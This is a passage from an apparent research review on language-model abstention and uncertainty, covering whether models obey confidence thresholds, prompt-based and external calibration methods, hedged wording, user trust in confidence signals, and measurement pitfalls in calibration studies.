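c × a + (1 − c) × t = t + c × (a − t)

A model that always abstains scores t, so a lower score means that the share of correct answers among those it gave was below the threshold. All four models were overconfident in this sense.

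### More abstention without obedience

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether smaller open models follow instructions to abstain when unsure. The study used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), one from each of three post-training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Moon tested abstention on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold t, and added that an abstention would score t. In half of the tests, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon varied the threshold and this line separately.

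At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained, including some larger models that Moon added:

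| Model | Rule only, 50% → 90% threshold | Rule and "I abstain" line, 50% → 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% → 5% | 95% → 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% → 8% | 92% → 94% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% → 66% | 79% → 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 19% | 63% → 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% → 14% | 38% → 41% |

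An abstention rate of 93% can't rise much further, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had much lower rates and still abstained only about three percentage points more at the higher threshold.

Decisions on individual questions are further evidence that models don't obey the instruction. A model that abstains at a threshold of 50% should also abstain at 90%, because its chance of being right is still too low. With the rule alone, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. This is consistent with obedience only if the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

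Decisions were much more consistent with the "I abstain" line. The flat abstention rate doesn't by itself prove that the checkpoints failed to follow the instructions, because a model that estimated less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly every question would abstain this often at every threshold. Such estimates would be far too low, though. The checkpoints could have answered nearly half of the questions at the 50% threshold and been right about 70% of the time, as the results for an external threshold will show.

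The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the 75% threshold, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. With no threshold and only a line allowing it to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time.

Training didn't remove this sensitivity to wording. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain at two stated thresholds, which goes beyond inference-time methods. At a 75% threshold, which it wasn't trained on, the model answered 1% of the questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of only a few words, the model answered more than 90%.

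A model that abstains often can still be wrong when it does answer. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the final OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at the 75% threshold, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

### What obeying a threshold requires

According to Moon, a model can obey an instruction to abstain when unsure only if abstaining is an available reply, the model compares the threshold with a probability of being right, and it has a usable estimate of that probability. The "I abstain" line helps only with the first requirement, which explains how it can raise abstention so much without making models respond to the threshold.

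To test the comparison separately, Moon gave the models the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct (for example, 80%), and the rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, it should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if the threshold is 90%.

Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between those two thresholds when the stated chance was 60% to 85%. Moon then subtracted the change at stated chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right decision is the same at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model whose decisions change gradually around the right thresholds can also score well below 1, but Moon calculates that even a fairly gradual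 change would score 0.22.

The final OLMo 3 responded somewhat to the threshold. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it switched from abstaining to answering at stated chances of about 55%, 64% and 68%. Tülu 3 moved in the wrong direction. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and one Tülu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. Some models can therefore partly apply the rule to numbers alone but don't do so when they also see their own answer. Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the stated chance, so the test doesn't fully isolate their ability to compare the stated chance with the threshold.

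To test whether a model abstains based on a good estimate of its chances of being right, researchers must compare it with another method at matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same number of questions. Otherwise, the method that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer errors. If the model abstains on 200 questions, the researcher also withholds the 200 answers with the lowest P(True) and counts how many right answers each method loses.

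With the rule alone, the checkpoints lost about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they did with P(True). They lost about 6 fewer than when abstentions were based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, but that difference could be due to chance. Both results also depended on how Moon graded the replies, so they don't settle whether the models ignore what they know.

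With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7–9% of the questions, and their best guesses on those were right about 85% of the time, compared with 47% on all questions. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) gave 87–89%, and the differences could be due to chance. So the models were good at choosing which questions to answer, but the threshold didn't affect how many they answered.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

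Software can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and the software shows the answer only if P(True), recalibrated with isotonic regression on graded answers, exceeds t. Raising t can then never increase the number of answers. These are averages for the 12 checkpoints, where the gain is the score above always abstaining:

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered, accuracy | Gain | External threshold: answered, accuracy | Gain | Gain with perfect selection |
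|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7%, 82% | 0.025 | 46%, 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9%, 84% | 0.008 | 17%, 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8%, 81% | −0.005 | 4%, 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because it let the models answer far more questions. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% neither method gained much over never answering.

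In this test, the graded answers came from the same two datasets as the test questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, the external method lost its advantage. At the 75% threshold, it let through 29% of the answers and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, which implies that only about half of those answers were right. The "I abstain" line, which needs no graded answers, scored 0.071 higher than the external method. At the 50% threshold, the external method also scored slightly lower than the line, but the difference could be due to chance.

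Moving the correction from PopQA to TriviaQA was much safer. It made the software too cautious, but the external threshold still clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50% and did about as well at 75%. The correction keeps the answers in the same order, so changing the dataset affects only where the cutoff falls. Anyone applying such a threshold to new questions should therefore grade some of them first. In a separate test on the final OLMo 3, a 75% threshold did worse than always abstaining when Moon fitted the correction to 100 graded answers, but better with 200.

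### Payoffs, stated confidence and norms in one prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get better decisions from the model itself by giving it more to work with. Their prompt has three components:

- It asks for a stated confidence along with the answer.
- It announces payoffs, usually +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".
- It lists five norms, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

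With these payoffs, answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. That exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 70%, so the prompt implies a threshold without stating one.

The researchers tested each question in two stages. The model first answers or abstains. If it abstains, a second prompt forces it to give its best guess, which shows whether the abstention prevented an error or withheld a right answer. The researchers combine the results into one score:

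J = share of errors caught + share of right answers kept − 1

J is the correction rate minus the damage rate, where an abstention counts as a loss of high confidence. It is 1 if the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, and it averages zero if the model abstains at random.

They compared the prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with simple thresholding, which keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence. Simple thresholding used the same coverage as I-CALM. These are the results on PopQA:

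| Model | Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Simple thresholding | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simple thresholding | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.328 |
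| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| Llama-3-8B | Simple thresholding | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |

The plain instruction made Llama-3-8B abstain on almost everything, much as the "I abstain" line did with Moon's checkpoints. I-CALM avoided this, and for Llama-3-8B it also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than simple thresholding did, but more than half of the answers Llama-3-8B gave were still wrong.

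For GPT-5 mini, simple thresholding did slightly better, but I-CALM was better calibrated. I-CALM's expected calibration error over all questions was 10.4 points, compared with 17.2 for the confidence used in simple thresholding.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average. J fell 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama-3-8B, so the average depends heavily on Llama-3-8B, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

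They also tested GPT-5 mini with one component removed at a time. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions and J fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and J fell to 0.30. Without the norms, it answered 68% and J fell to 0.38.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because they don't hold coverage, the share of questions answered, constant. J is zero when a model answers everything or nothing, so a change in coverage alone can raise it. The researchers found that all the versions lay close to one curve relating the abstention rate to the error rate, so the components seem mainly to change how often GPT-5 mini abstains. The same problem affects a broader test on five models and three datasets, in which the full prompt had a higher J than two simpler versions in 14 of 15 combinations.

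In a test with extreme payoffs, GPT-5 mini took little account of the payoffs when deciding whether to answer. In the table below, the thresholds are calculated from the payoffs, and the shares of questions answered from the paper's error and retention rates. The first row's results match those of the version without norms.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Questions answered |
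|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 43% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large had no visible effect, although it should have made the model abstain on almost all of the questions. Raising the reward for abstaining made it abstain more often, but it still answered 43% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was 40 times the reward for a correct answer.

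### Does confidence drive abstention?

A model that misapplies a threshold could still base its abstentions on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first had the models answer all of them. This gave a token confidence for each answer, which they recalibrated on separate questions.

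They then added a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or topic. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

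To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones and added the resulting direction to its activations as it ran. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

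This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the questions based on the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly act on the abstention option itself. A statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which nearly determines the model's choice.

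The extra abstentions also improved accuracy only slightly. When steering reduced Gemma's coverage from 93% to 33.5%, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 53.7% to 59.2%.

In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers fitted a curve to its decisions, from which the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is approximately

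threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model's balance point is the stated threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. For an obedient model with accurate confidence, this would equal its confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, its balance point was only 46%, so it tended to abstain at any higher threshold. At 100% confidence, the balance point was 82%, so with a threshold of 90% it was more likely to abstain than answer even when it seemed certain. The shift toward abstaining was also gradual. At a threshold 31 points above the balance point, the chance of abstaining was still only 73%.

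Some of this mismatch could arise because the researchers' recalibrated confidence differs from whatever estimate the model uses. But accuracy rose by only about one point for every ten-point increase in the threshold.

The other models weighted their confidence differently, with multipliers of 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when first given the option. The results therefore show what some large models can do with a suitable prompt, not how a typical model responds.

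### How larger models differ

The large models in these studies abstained more when the stated threshold rose, while Moon's smaller models did not. Size is one possible reason, but Kumaran and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions that always listed abstention as an option, and they prompted the model to assess its confidence first. Moon cites an earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which leading models made better decisions when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the payoffs in separate steps.

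Moon's own results allow a closer comparison, because models of different sizes received the same prompts. The table shows the score for applying a supplied probability, where 1 is perfect, and the change in abstention when the threshold rose from 50% to 90% with the "I abstain" line:

| Models | Applying a supplied probability, smaller → larger | Change in abstention, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
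| OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | 0.01 → 0.25 | −0.4 → +0.6 points |
| OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.09 → 0.13 | +0.2 → +0.8 points |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 0.15 → 0.46 | −0.6 → +3.4 points |

The larger model in each pair was better at comparing a given probability with the threshold, but this hardly affected its decisions about its own answers.

A larger model can also score well without obeying. With the rule alone and a threshold of 75%, OLMo 2 32B scored clearly better than a model that always abstains, while the 7B version scored far worse than one. The 32B model's score implies that about 88% of its answers were right. But it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, so its abstention rate barely changed and happened to suit the 75% threshold. If its accuracy were the same at the 90% threshold, it would score worse than a model that never answers.

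## How should doubt be put into words?

A model that abstains when unsure withholds right answers along with wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) illustrate this with a simulated model that is well calibrated, gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its right answers. They propose that models give doubtful answers too, but word them as doubtful.

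A model that is unsure when Glasgow Central Station opened could add a hedging word ("It probably opened in 1876"), use a softer verb ("The evidence suggests 1876") or state what it doesn't know ("It opened in the 1870s, but I don't know the year"). The last is often the most useful because the reader then knows what to check. Yona and colleagues add that the wording should reflect the reason for the doubt. A reader who sees "It depends on what you meant" can ask a clearer question, and one who sees "I do not recall" can look for another source, but "probably" doesn't show which of these would help.

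### From "probably" to a number

To test whether a hedge matches a model's accuracy, researchers need to know how much confidence the hedge conveys. Terranova and colleagues collected confidence ranges for 80 hedged answers in each language, from seven to ten native speakers per answer. They fitted a probability distribution to each answer's ranges. This distribution is wide when the hedge is vague or readers disagree about it.

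The average range was 39–61% in English, 34–60% in Japanese and 47–69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than most other groups, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. Some of these differences may come from the phrases, because GPT-5 mini produced a separate set for each language. The researchers excluded six people whose ratings of very strong or very weak phrases seemed implausible, so ordinary readers may disagree more.

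Hedges were poorly calibrated even with these human ratings as a guide. On open questions, hedges from chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 49 points, compared with 54 for token confidence. Token confidence was better calibrated than hedges on multiple-choice questions.

Asking people to rate how confident thousands of answers sound is expensive, so many studies have a language model do it, after showing it some phrases with human ratings. The results depend on the judge and its instructions. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, chose a judge and instructions that produced scores with a 0.67 correlation with human ratings of short answers, compared with only 0.21 for an earlier study's setup. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 for a newer judge. But even a judge whose scores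 correlate perfectly with human ratings could score every phrase 20 points too high, which would make a calibrated model look overconfident.

A phrase could also have a stable meaning in one model's answers even if readers interpret it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other answers contradicted that sentence, then averaged the confidence across all sentences containing the same phrase. GPT-5's averages differed from its confidence in new sentences by 11 points on the same dataset and by 26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with differences of 8 and 12 points.

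Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order on every dataset, but this was largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often little from whether it used "probably" or "I think".

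### Choosing the hedge outside the model

Software can choose the hedge instead. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start from a list of hedging phrases, each with an estimate of the confidence that readers perceive in it. The method then has five steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the software keeps an answer from the largest group with the same meaning.
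2. The software estimates confidence from the answer's wording, from token probabilities or from agreement among the 20 answers.
3. Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers, corrects the estimate.
4. The software finds the five phrases on the list that best match the corrected confidence.
5. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases.

If the corrected confidence in the answer 1876 is 40%, "It opened in 1876" might become "It may have opened in 1876", with the answer itself unchanged.

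The paper evaluates the wording with ECE and with a new measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), which compares readers' belief in an answer before and after they learn whether it is right. It describes the confidence that readers perceive by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more. Learning that the answer is right adds 1 to α, and learning that it is wrong adds 1 to β. Then

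FD = (α + β) × KL(belief after, belief before)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower is better. If α is 8 and β is 2, readers perceive 80% confidence, and FD is 0.12 if the answer is right and 1.80 if it is wrong.

FD can improve when answers express too much doubt. Suppose such answers are right 80% of the time. Their average FD is then 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 1.80 = 0.46. If the wording conveyed only 70% confidence (α = 7, β = 3), the average would be 0.38, which is better even though 80% is the accurate confidence. FD is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a reduction in FD should be confirmed with ECE.

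Yeh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 31 billion parameters on MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. They fitted Platt scaling on one dataset and applied it either to other questions from that dataset or to a different one. These are the average reductions, calculated from the paper's results:

| Source of the confidence estimate | ECE, same dataset | ECE, different dataset | FD, same dataset | FD, different dataset |
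|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer | 40% | 26% | 45% | 43% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 45% | 47% | 54% |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 51% | 44% | 51% | 52% |

Corrections derived from one dataset also worked on others, sometimes better than the other dataset's own correction. On MMLU, a correction from TruthfulQA lowered ECE by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own. The researchers explain that a dataset with strong miscalibration produces a stronger correction, which helps on other datasets if their errors go in the same direction. The same correction would worsen calibration on questions where a model is already too cautious.

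In these tests, three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not people, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The same models had scored the phrases on the list. The results show that rewriting produces the intended level of confidence as these models measure it. The researchers checked the models' judgments against human ratings, but a test with human readers would be stronger evidence.

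### Prompts that match wording to uncertainty

MetaFaith, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses only a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the prompt, which describes the chat model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. The same prompt works for every dataset.

The aim is to match the wording to the model's own uncertainty, not directly to its accuracy. For each claim in an answer, one judge scores how decisive the wording sounds, and the researchers measure confidence by the claim's agreement with 20 further answers. The score is

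faithfulness = 1 − mean of |decisiveness − confidence|

They average it so that ten levels of confidence count equally. A model that states everything flatly always has a decisiveness of 1 and scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets. The best of several simple requests to express uncertainty, chosen separately for each dataset, raised these averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

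MetaFaith improved on a simple request by up to 0.24 and largely preserved accuracy. In a separate comparison on PopQA, the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the part about hedged language:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
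| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

About half to three quarters of the improvement remained, so a large part of the effect came from showing the models how to hedge. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. That is evidence that people like the wording, but it doesn't show that the wording helps them make better decisions.

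Matching a model's wording to how often its answers agree also doesn't prevent errors that the model repeats every time, because stating them without hedging then counts as "faithful". Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

### The cost of hedging everything

Writing "probably" in every answer is no more informative than stating 60% every time, and readers may learn to ignore the word.

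MetaFaith's score doesn't rule out such uniform hedging. Suppose a model sounds 50% confident in every answer, while its true confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The two differ by 25 points on average, so the model scores 0.75. No result in the table above is higher than that. The improvement could therefore come partly from moderate hedging everywhere, rather than from hedging more when the model is less confident.

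A test by Liu and Cohan adds to this concern. They gave four models a similar prompt about self-awareness and measured how much average confidence varied between phrases, relative to its mean. The variation fell in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the choice of phrase became a weaker sign of the model's confidence. The models may still have hedged more often when they were unsure, which this measure doesn't capture.

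A study of hedging should report AUROC for the confidence that readers perceive, or at least how often the model hedges right answers and how often it hedges wrong ones.

### Saying less instead of hedging

A model can also reduce the risk of error by being less specific. "In the 1980s" is true whenever "in 1984" is, and in many other cases. In the Glasgow example, nine of the ten replies gave 1876 or 1879. "It opened in the late 1870s" covers both years and is true, although the most common reply was wrong.

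*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) automates the rewriting of a model's answer as a broader claim. The method draws 100 answers from Llama-3-8B and starts with the most common one. At each step, GPT-4o adds the answers closest in meaning and writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. The broader claim "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the still broader "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

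The researchers use graded questions to choose the share of the 100 answers that a claim must cover so that, with high probability, the error rate on new questions of the same kind stays below a set limit. On SimpleQA, this method let the small Llama model give true answers more often than GPT-4o, which gets 38% right.

That comparison favors the vaguer model, because GPT-4o had to give the exact answer and the grading didn't penalize vagueness. "A coastal city" counts as a true answer to which US city is the largest, but it hardly helps. The researchers also measured informativeness, which fell steadily as the claims covered more answers. Less specific wording is most useful when the reader needs only the approximate fact. Someone who needs the exact year would learn more from "probably 1879, possibly 1876".

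### Doubt about single claims

A long answer usually mixes claims that deserve different levels of confidence. Liu and colleagues give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", in which the hedge applies only to the birth year. To do this systematically, software splits the answer into claims and estimates confidence in each. It can then hedge, generalize or remove the doubtful claims and leave the rest unchanged.

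Estimating confidence is harder than for short answers, because other replies may not mention the claim. Suppose 4 of 20 further biographies confirm a birth year and the other 16 leave it out. The *MetaFaith* formula counts each omission as half a disagreement, which gives a confidence of 60%. Liu and Cohan count only contradictions as disagreement, which gives 100%. Neither figure is clearly right, because an omission may mean only that the detail is minor, and correcting them requires graded claims.

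Jiang and colleagues applied their approach to biographies by training a second Llama-3-8B to make individual claims less specific. The rewritten biographies contained a larger share of supported claims. Without this training, the same model didn't reliably adjust its rewrites to the requested level of confidence.

Doubt about single claims is less intrusive for readers than a warning on the whole answer. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging a particular date or line of code. But *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

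### What readers do with the signals

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are. In an account by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what people think a model knows and what it does know. The discrimination gap concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers says adjusted explanations can help users with both.

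Readers also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely it agreed with a source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A short label such as "85% likely to be correct" would rule out some of these interpretations.

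The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a hedge with source icons. The signals were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

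On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence signals at 3.77 and answers with low-confidence signals at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence signal thus influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right, but neither influenced them much. Even with a low-confidence signal, participants leaned toward believing the answer.

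After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a clear effect on their trust. This only slightly weakens the case for confidence signals, which are meant to help before the truth is known. Correctness now mattered far more, with trust rising by 0.45 points on average after right answers and falling by 1.42 after wrong ones. The researchers report the sharpest drops after errors given with high confidence.

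The experiment couldn't test whether accurate signals improve decisions, because half of its signals were misleading by design. Each participant also saw only one answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people learn to rely on hedges that prove informative or to ignore hedges that appear on every answer.

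## Which measurement choices can create or hide a reduction?

A before-and-after test of an inference-time method should change only the method. The text around an answer, the grading and the number of questions also affect how overconfident a model appears, so they can create a false reduction or hide a real one.

### The text before the answer

Token confidence depends on everything that comes before the answer, so the same answer can have very different token confidence after different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, giving a short guess and a probability in one reply. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 answers.

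The researchers then held the answers, the stated probabilities and the grades fixed. They placed each answer after different texts and calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time, so only token confidence could change. These are averages over the 20 combinations:

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" in the user's turn | 14.9% | 0.568 |
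| Question, with "Answer:" in the model's turn | 18.5% | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 56.2% | 0.722 |
| Instruction to give a guess and a probability | 73.2% | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looks better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Most of the change came from the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" made little difference.

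Between the first and last rows, the ECE of token confidence changed by 28.7 points on average, nearly as much as the average difference of 30.4 points between the ECEs of stated and token confidence in the first row. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated, counting only reversals too large to be sampling error.

Average ECE can hide a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the full instruction. Its average ECE was almost the same after both prompts, at 30.9 and 30.8 points, because increases in some combinations canceled out decreases in others.

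A method that adds an instruction to the prompt can change token confidence simply because the text before the answer is different. Corrections fitted to graded answers also depend on that text. Kim and Kang fitted a correction with one text before the answers, then applied it to the same answers with a second text before them. The Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted using the second text.

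The effect was at least as large in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for four of the five main models when they chose a letter from listed options. All the tests used open models and short English answers.

Kim and Kang's checklist asks anyone comparing stated and token confidence to report:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- that token confidence and the grade both refer to the model's own answer, not the reference answer
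- the full text before the answer, including the chat template, when they measured token confidence
- how they combined the token probabilities
- the grading rule and the answer format
- a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, as well as ECE
- how they calculated ECE, including the bins
- intervals for the difference, naming a better signal only where the intervals support it
- the source and exact wording of any answer they gave the model to rate

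The form of an answer affects models' stated confidence. TriviaQA accepts several forms of each answer, and stated confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form than for the first alternative listed, although both were correct.

### Equivalent requests for confidence

Stated confidence can differ between requests that mean the same thing. Meyer and colleagues kept DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 TriviaQA questions fixed and asked for confidence again with two prompts. One asked for the chance that the answer was right, from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the chance that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%.

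On average, confidence differed by 4 to 8 points from its value under the researchers' original request, and 4 to 9 of the 99 answers crossed an 80% threshold. For Sonnet, some of this difference may be random variation between replies, because the interface didn't let the researchers set the sampling temperature.

Studies that count how many confident errors a prompt removes also need to measure how many answers cross the confidence threshold after a neutral rewording. If a neutral rewording moves 9 answers across the threshold, a new prompt that moves 10 is weak evidence that its instructions reduce overconfidence.

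### Missing numbers and changed answers

Dropping replies that lack a usable confidence number can create an apparent reduction in overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 points. With a new prompt, the model gives the same answers but omits the number on 20 hard questions, of which it got 6 right. Of the other 80 answers, 64 (80%) are right, so the gap appears to fall to 10 points.

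Kim and Kang had to drop about 10% of Ministral-3-8B's replies on TruthfulQA, where long answers often reached the length limit before the model gave a probability. In a second test, they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and kept only replies with the label "Probability:". They kept 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies but at least 99% of every other model's.

Studies should therefore report how often each method's confidence scores are missing and how accurate the answers excluded as a result are. They should also compare methods on the questions for which both produced a score. More lenient software can recover scores from some replies, but it may pick up the wrong number. When Kim and Kang's software found no label, it used the first number between 0 and 1. This rule supplied 331 of the 19,604 scores, and excluding them hardly changed the main result.

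A new prompt can also change the model's answers. When Kim and Kang asked the same questions without requesting a probability, the wording of the answer changed for 59.5% of them, though many of these answers may have meant the same thing. Higher accuracy may therefore explain part of a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. If mean confidence falls from 90% to 85% while accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gap shrinks by 15 points, 5 from lower confidence and 10 from higher accuracy.

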